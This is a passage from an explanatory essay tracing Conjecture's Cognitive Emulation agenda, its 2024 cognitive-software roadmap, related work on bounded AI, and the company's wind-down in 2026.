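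The commenter with the neuroscience background also defended CoEm against the charge that human-like minds would be as hard to inspect as humans. Researchers could read every connection in a CoEm and run it through the same test thousands of times with different settings, which nobody can do with a brain. But they could do the same with GPT-4 if they had its weights, and it would still be a black box. This access makes a CoEm easier to study than a brain, but it would need its understandable structure to be easier to study than the networks it was supposed to replace.

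### A former intern's account

The clearest answer to the question about competition came from a former Conjecture intern, who published an account of the company's strategy in February 2024. The account, first drafted at Conjecture in the summer of 2023, was an attempt at an ideological Turing test, in which you describe a view well enough that the people who hold it recognise it as theirs. Conjecture staff had commented on a draft and responded well to it, but it was still the author's own interpretation. The author did not agree with all of the vision it described, and did not claim that most employees shared it.

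On this reading, CoEm allowed for a high "alignment tax", which is the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe. Most safety researchers try to keep this tax low because they expect AI companies to ignore any method with a high tax. CoEm instead assumed that its developers would control how advanced AI was built from the start, and that international governance would be strong enough to stop anyone else from building a more competitive but unsafe system.

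The author also treated boundedness as a matter of degree. A system becomes more bounded whenever its developers use a smaller language model or move more of its reasoning into short steps that people can verify. The immediate aim was only to show that this could be done, and developers would then shrink the black boxes over the years. The company's campaigning was supposed to buy time for this by persuading people that black-box AGI was a choice rather than the natural course of events.

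One reader asked whether the few developers who kept working on black boxes would win. The author answered that CoEm assumed governments could already enforce rules against them. If the author had understood the company correctly, Wasil and his co-authors were right to suspect that the plan depended on "ambitious global coordination". Conjecture's own July introduction, however, had described reliable AI for business workflows and had not mentioned needing a worldwide ban first.

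## What became of CoEm between 2024 and 2026?

On 2 December 2024 Conjecture published a new plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which divided the company's work into five phases. The first four were about "cognitive software" and the tools for writing it, and the fifth was Cognitive Emulation (CoEm).

### Cognitive software

Cognitive software does jobs that people can do from written instructions but that programmers can't spell out in ordinary code. As a rule of thumb, Leahy and Alfour asked whether you could write the task on a sheet of paper, hand it to an intern and expect a reasonable result. Sorting a week's complaints by how angry the customers are would qualify, but adding up invoices wouldn't, because ordinary software already does that.

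Language models could do much of this work by late 2024. Leahy and Alfour objected to how developers got them to do it, which they compared to a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database. The database had millions of lines of code that nobody fully understood and thousands of settings that affected one another. An engineer who changed one line had to run millions of tests, which took days, and then adjust the settings until the failures went away. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were worse off, because Oracle's engineers could at least test one small piece of code by itself. When a language model fails, its developers can reword the request or train it on more data, but they can't predict what else will change.

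In ordinary software, a team that doesn't understand its own program eventually can't add a feature without breaking others, so the program stops improving. Neural networks improve with more data and computing power even when their developers don't understand them. So while we can assume that the builder of a faster aeroplane knows more about aeroplanes, we can't assume that the builder of a more capable AI knows more about AI.

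The roadmap also had a new argument about responsibility, which is a decent reason to want readable software even if nobody ever builds an AGI. If an engineer at Facebook wrote a line of code that made an ethnic minority's posts less visible, a court could find the line and everyone who approved it. But the company can blame the algorithm if a trained recommendation system does the same thing.

The essay also shows how far Conjecture's emphasis had moved since 2023. Much of it is about "slop", low-quality AI-generated material such as the fake pictures that filled an image search for baby peacocks. One reader of the LessWrong copy, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, wrote that Conjecture had "lost the plot". The reader had liked the company's focus on AI that might kill everyone, and saw the essay as a rant about AI art. That is a little unfair, since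 the essay opens by warning that humanity would probably not survive being automated. But much of what follows would apply to any badly written software.

### From Tactics to Cognitive Emulation

The first phase was a web platform called Tactics. A user wrote a short script, or "tactic", that could call a language model. The platform ran the script as an online service and managed the database, logins and servers. The roadmap's one-line example prompts a model for a random fluffy mammal. Leahy and Alfour explained that poor infrastructure had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had.

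In the second phase, Conjecture would develop its own programming language, CTAC (Cognitive TACtics), which was about halfway between ordinary code and written requests to a language model. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, inspired the language. Coq has a command that tries a step and restores the proof if the step fails. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI, such as "reflect", which would make a system examine the record of what it had just done, and "reify", which would turn such a record into a reusable tactic. Leahy and Alfour called the existing language an early proof of concept, "far, far from feature complete".

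They also presented language design as an answer to alignment, because programming languages exist to tell a computer what a person wants. This works well when the computer carries out each instruction exactly. In CTAC, a language model carries out some instructions, and it can misinterpret a clear one or do something else.

The third phase was "horizontal scaling", which means covering more tasks of about the same difficulty. Leahy and Alfour used Voyager as their example, a research system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft only by writing small programs. Each program was a skill, such as making a chest or mining coal, and later skills could call earlier ones. The system therefore stored what it learned as code that people could read, although GPT-4 itself remained a black box.

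Leahy and Alfour admitted that a Voyager given unrestricted access to a whole computer would have no bound on what it might learn or do. They proposed that people read each new skill before it runs, watch it while it runs, and examine the record afterwards. They also proposed using complexity measures to reject code too tangled to check. But Voyager's skill library had quickly become messy, with skills such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2" alongside the sensible ones.

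Tidier skills would help, but somebody also has to know what the skills can do together. If a library holds 200 of them, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 ways to run two in a row, and 8 million ways to run three. A reviewer can read 200 short programs in a few weeks, but not 8 million combinations. Wasil and his co-authors illustrated this forecasting problem with the two-year-old. The roadmap says that the third phase must solve it, and lists better debuggers and stricter programming languages as ways to try. These could rule out many combinations at once, as Rust rules out whole classes of memory error, but only if somebody can state the forbidden behaviour precisely.

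The fourth phase, "vertical scaling", covered harder tasks that would require better language models. Conjecture wanted to replace bulk training with "deliberate teaching", in which developers would add one piece of knowledge, check whether and how the model had absorbed it, see what else had changed, and undo the step if they disliked the result. An existing model contains an enormous amount that nobody has checked, and Leahy and Alfour wrote that "reverse engineering seems hopeless". They therefore imagined starting from an "Empty Language Model" that had learned patterns but no facts. Developers could then record what they had put into it and what it had inferred from that.

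Facts and patterns may not be so easy to separate. A model that learned its patterns from human writing might be unable to name the capital of France but still have learned that people like flattery. Removing facts afterwards is hard too. Another LessWrong reader reported *almost* removing the information about who Michael Jordan was from a small Google model. Conjecture couldn't afford to build an Empty Language Model, so it worked on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and hoped to predict what a model would infer from a given set of facts. Leahy and Alfour called this research highly speculative but wrote, without giving results, that they had made significant progress and "think we know how to get all the way".

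Only the fifth phase required software to solve problems as people do. Leahy and Alfour's example was the tricks that mathematicians use to find proofs, which they mostly pass on by word of mouth. Collecting such tricks in a form that software could reuse would be a major milestone. Conjecture said it had done a fair amount of work on this phase, but its account of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it "will have to wait for another day". That account would have distinguished a CoEm from carefully engineered software that uses language models.

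### What did the roadmap answer?

Wasil and his co-authors had asked for building blocks, and the roadmap named some that people could try. A tactic runs in a specific way, which makes it more concrete than the "AI macros" in Conjecture's July 2023 introduction. Voyager also partly meets the co-authors' request for past work, but it was built outside Conjecture, and Leahy and Alfour cited it partly as a warning.

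The roadmap comes closest to describing an experiment in its fourth phase, which aimed to stop a model from picking up human psychology from the comments that programmers leave in code. A researcher could write down what a model would learn about people from such code, train the model on it, and then test the prediction. This would fairly test whether developers can predict a model's abilities, but the roadmap doesn't present the phase as such a test or specify what result would count as failure.

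The roadmap is clearer about competition. Leahy and Alfour wrote that the whole plan assumes people will choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and referred readers to the policy proposal *A Narrow Path* for how that might happen. So the former intern had correctly understood that CoEm depended on somebody restraining its rivals.

Conjecture had become less secretive by then. In 2023 it had withheld nearly all technical detail, but now it was inviting developers, researchers and companies to sign up for an alpha test. Perhaps it saw little danger in sharing Tactics, which made it easier to call other companies' language models but revealed little about how to build a better one.

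### What Conjecture released

Tactics and an early CTAC were open to users in December 2024. Conjecture followed the roadmap with two tutorials that month. One explained how to build a copy of Infinite Craft, a browser game in which players combine things such as fire and water and a language model generates the result. The other was for a simple text game. These are reasonable ways to introduce a programming tool, but they provide no evidence about bounding, since a game like Infinite Craft is fun largely because players can't predict the results.

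The roadmap doesn't give the number of users or measure how reliable any tactic was. None of Conjecture's public accounts of CoEm, from the February 2023 announcement to the roadmap, reports a test in which its developers predicted a system's limits and then checked them. Conjecture did describe internal debugging tools that it was not yet ready to release. It may also have tested predictions of a system's limits privately, but outsiders can't use private results to decide whether the method works.

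The name CoEm was also falling out of use. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a yearly survey whose compilers spent about an hour on each entry, listed the work as "Conjecture: Cognitive Software". A year earlier, the survey had listed Cognitive Emulation among the theoretical agendas, with a question mark where its 2023 outputs would go. The 2024 edition moved it to the agendas with public outputs, under "safety by design", a category it described as "figuring out how to avoid using deep learning". That description fits the original aspiration better than the software, because every tactic that calls a language model uses deep learning.

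### Bounded AI outside Conjecture

In March 2025 Mateusz made a case for bounding AI in advance in a LessWrong post, *Bounded AI might be viable*. He did the work at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation separate from Conjecture, so his post was not a continuation of CoEm. But he quoted Conjecture's 2023 announcement as an example of a similar idea, and he borrowed his description of the alignment problem from Adam Shimi, who had written an essay on AGI risk with Leahy, Alfour and others.

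Conjecture wanted to keep systems at roughly the human level, whereas Mateusz wanted them to be very strong at some things and weak at others. His AI laboratory assistant would understand the medical literature and design experiments, but would be bad at persuading people and unable to copy itself to another computer. He used the term "Goldilocks Zone" for the range where a system is strong enough to be useful but not too strong to be safe. Operators would also need to be able to interrupt the system before any damage became serious.

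His best existing example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has been very useful to biologists and is not going to take over the world. It is also a large trained network that doesn't work out protein shapes the way a human would. This suggests that developers can sometimes bound a system by giving it a narrow job, even without the understanding of its internal reasoning that Conjecture thought they needed.

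But Conjecture had hoped to use CoEms for alignment research, and a narrow job wouldn't have allowed that. Mateusz wrote that developers must know a field well enough to limit what an AI can do in it, and that this rules out automating alignment research, except for subtasks that people can reliably check. For that research, a CoEm would have needed some other source of safety, which is presumably why human-like reasoning mattered so much to the original proposal.

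Mateusz was also unsure whether the Goldilocks Zone exists. He noted that OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe perfectly, which suggests that an AI can have some abilities without others. But he didn't know how long such gaps would last, and a weakness nobody designed is a poor safety barrier. A commenter doubted that anyone yet knew how to make an AI reason very well in one field without making it good at reasoning in general. The commenter added that many other developers would soon be able to build more powerful systems anyway.

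### The end of Conjecture and the models of late 2026

In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective on his Substack, *Expedition to the Far Lands*, that Conjecture was winding down. He was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already advised, as its full-time US Director. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI worldwide, a condition that the roadmap took for granted. It has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* page describes him as now focused on policy.

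The companies he wanted to restrain kept developing their models. By November 2026, the strongest public models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). Both come from the kind of large-scale training that Conjecture wanted to replace. Conjecture released nothing that competed with them, which supports the suspicion that CoEm could not keep up without a ban.

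CoEms would probably have improved along with the language models inside them. But a stronger model can do more within a single step, so Conjecture would have had to choose between using the best available models and keeping each step small enough to understand.

CoEm's safety argument remains untested. Testing it would have required building a CoEm that could do difficult work, predicting its limits and then trying to push it past them, and Conjecture published no such trial. The success of large-scale training doesn't show whether a CoEm would have been safe.
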